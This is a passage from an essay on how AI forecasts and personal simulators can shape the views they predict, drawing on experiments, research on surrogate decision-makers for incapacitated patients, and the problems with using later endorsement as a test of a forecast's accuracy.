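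The reason people gave less is unclear. In a third group, a human expert decided whether participants would see their predictions. Those whose expert withheld the prediction gave only about 29%, so the content of a prediction can't explain their behaviour. Perhaps they disliked hearing that the expert found the tool unhelpful.

The model was also less accurate than its description suggested. Gorny and colleagues told participants that it was 85% more accurate than random guessing, because it was right about 62% of the time and a random choice among three ranges would be right 33% of the time. But roughly 70% of the decisions in the model's data fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate than using the model. Relative to that baseline, the model's skill score was about 1 − 0.38/0.30, or −0.27. A forecast can apparently affect people even if it contains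 little information about them.

If researchers checked Ana's simulator only by whether her rating fell within a predicted range, they could miss an effect like this. They should compare the exact ratings of people who saw their forecast with those of people who didn't.

Even that may not be enough, because people may react to a forecast they haven't seen. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, turned a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem into an experiment. Participants could take only box B, or both box B and box A, which always held $1. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only box B, and nothing otherwise.

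| | AI predicted "B alone" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes B alone** | $3 | $0 |
| **Takes both** | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only box B, whatever B contains. But someone who thinks the AI can predict her choice may reason that if she takes only B, the AI will have predicted this and the $3 will be there. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

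In the first two studies, 41% to 45% of people took B alone when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% to 26% when they thought a random device had filled the box. Overall, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39, although no AI had made a prediction.

The four studies had 1,305 participants in total. One used imagined situations, such as a job interview, instead of money. Its participants gave up the sure benefit in 27% of choices when an AI had supposedly made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had, so the effect is not specific to AI.

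When participants chose, they did not know what the AI had predicted. So hiding the simulator's 7 from Ana may not be enough if she knows a forecast exists. A careful test would also include people who had heard nothing about forecasts. The effect on Ana could well be smaller, though, because her rating doesn't earn her a prize that depends on the prediction.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. The AI always predicted "B alone" for some of them and "both" for the others. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Most of the rise came from people who kept finding box B empty because the AI had predicted "both", and who increasingly took both boxes. That was a sensible way to stop losing money, whether or not they had any faith in the AI. Still, if Ana's simulator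 matches her better every year, its developer should check whether the simulator has improved or Ana has adapted to it.

A conversation can also influence people even if it includes no forecast. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the shift towards personal concerns after a chat with a language model came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the next task, the differences from the control group were only between −0.06 and +0.08 points. How intelligent or trustworthy people found the AI did not significantly predict how much they shifted, so asking Ana whether she trusts the simulator would be a poor test of whether it has influenced her. Researchers should also measure her values again some time after her last conversation with it, although even a brief shift would matter if she made an important decision that day.

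Some systems combine a forecast with a conversation. Future You, developed at MIT, lets people chat with an AI-generated version of themselves at age 60. If an older "Ana" told Ana she was glad she had given up meat, the chatbot would be encouraging that outcome as well as predicting it, and Ana might be particularly inclined to trust it. If her later view matched the forecast, that would then be weak evidence that the forecast had been accurate. The test of showing people randomly chosen high or low forecasts would work here too, with people randomly assigned to future selves who hold different views.

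### Choosing for a patient who can't choose

Doctors and families often have to act on a forecast of what a patient would choose when the patient can't confirm it. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain substituted judgment, the usual rule that a surrogate (normally a close relative) should choose as the patient would have. Under this rule, a son deciding about dialysis for his unconscious mother should ask what she would choose, even if he would choose differently for her.

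Surrogates often mispredict which treatments patients would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review led by David Shalowitz, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in various situations, such as a coma, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Among the studies in a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71%, and in some of them discussion was associated with greater accuracy.

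One possible reason for the errors is that people use themselves as a guide. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships about end-of-life decisions. The participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would. This resembles projection bias, except that they projected their preferences onto another person instead of their future selves. This isn't always a mistake, since couples may agree.

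High percentages can also make surrogates look better than they are. In a study of stroke treatment that is also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce. Surrogates also said yes 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed with patients by chance in 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of cases. This gives

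kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In one of the other scenarios, which involved joining a clinical trial, kappa was slightly below zero.

Some errors are unavoidable because patients' own answers vary. Suppose patients lean toward one answer but sometimes give the other, as Ana did on battery cages, and lean equally strongly on every question. If surrogates who always guessed the leaning were right 68% of the time, patients would repeat their own answers only 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%, of the time. If patients are more consistent than that, some of the errors come from surrogates misjudging which way patients lean.

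Even perfectly consistent answers might not be the right ones to predict. Unconscious patients can't say what they want, so the studies rely on what people say in advance about situations they have not been in. Healthy people expect to be much less happy on dialysis than dialysis patients say they are, so their advance refusals of treatment may rest partly on a mistaken forecast.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On the same set of relatively easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. A rule that also used age, religion and other characteristics would probably be more accurate than relatives.

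In 2024, the ethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal predictor, a language model trained on what the patient has written, such as emails, and possibly on medical records. This partly answers the criticism that statistics about similar people ignore the patient's own reasons. But emails about work and holidays may reveal little about whether the patient would accept a ventilator, and nothing written in good health can show how months of illness would change the patient's mind. The model might also produce a convincing explanation, in the patient's style, for a choice the patient would not have made, and relatives could find that harder to question than a percentage.

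### Why relatives keep the decision

On accuracy alone, hospitals would have good reason to replace relatives as decision-makers once a better predictor existed, but Shalowitz and colleagues list other considerations. Letting relatives decide respects their place in the patient's life and may comfort them, though it may also burden them. Patients may care who makes the decision as well as what it is.

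*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one supported using algorithmic predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision. Some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. In Hieronymi's terms, they were asking what to do, which is a different question from what the patient would choose.

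Most of these reasons don't apply to a simulator. It has no family role for a hospital to respect, and putting it in charge would not comfort anyone the way looking after a dying parent might. So a developer can't justify letting a simulator decide by showing that it is right 68% of the time, as relatives are. Relatives have authority partly for reasons other than accuracy, which is the simulator's main qualification.

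But a patient could give a simulator authority by choosing it. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in advance whether they would prefer a surrogate or a statistical predictor to guide their treatment. A woman who wanted to spare her children the decision might reasonably choose the predictor, provided she knew how often it was wrong. Without such a choice, it is safer to show relatives the forecast and let them decide. The city council that recorded a simulated 7 for Ana has no such permission, and it faces no emergency because Ana is awake and can answer for herself.

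### Later endorsement as the standard

If the later Ana has the authority to settle her view, perhaps she should judge the simulator as well. After the month of study, researchers would ask whether she stands by the view she has reached, and count a forecast as correct only if it matched a view she endorsed. This would exclude answers she gave carelessly.

The first difficulty follows from Moran's account. If Ana has just rated animals' interests at 7 and someone asks whether 7 is right, she will think about animals again and probably say yes. People generally think their own beliefs are true, so her answer adds little information to the rating. She would add more by assessing how she came to hold the view.

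But the process that changed her view may also have changed how she assesses that process. Suppose 200 people who start at 5 read one of two lists of books, chosen at random. Those with the first list end at 7 on average, those with the second at 4, and 95% of each group say they are glad they read their list and stand by their conclusions. We can't judge from their endorsement which list was better. A company that chose the reading list could also make its own forecast come true and then cite people's satisfaction as proof of accuracy. In a more extreme case, Ana might spend the month with a group that praised her for every step towards 9, and end up endorsing both the 9 and the group.

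Using later endorsement as the standard can also favour one choice over another, because some choices leave more people able to endorse them. Suppose doctors ventilate 100 patients who had said they would refuse it. Forty recover, and 30 of them are glad to be alive. Three-quarters of those who can answer endorse the decision, but the other 60 can't tell us what they think. If the doctors had respected the refusals, hardly anyone would have been left to endorse that decision. A predictor trained to maximise later endorsement might therefore learn to recommend treatment for people who didn't want it.

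Researchers can learn more from a person's endorsement if they also ask about the process before it starts. They could tell Ana who will choose the books, whether she will talk to an AI and what the organisers stand to gain, and ask which of these influences she would accept. Afterwards, they could show her the strongest arguments from the other list and ask her again a year later. If she approved of the method beforehand and still holds her view after these checks, we have better reason to treat it as her reflective view. But neither her earlier nor her later judgment is neutral, and the two may conflict. She might, for example, have refused at first to read an author she would later be grateful for.

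Her refusal to endorse a view is stronger evidence than her endorsement. Suppose she says she wrote 7 only because she was tired and everyone else in the room agreed. The 7 is then a poor guide to her reflective view, and a simulator that predicted it deserves little credit. Researchers could leave such answers out when scoring forecasts, but they should decide in advance which complaints count. Otherwise a developer could discard the answers the simulator got wrong by finding fault with the months that led to them.
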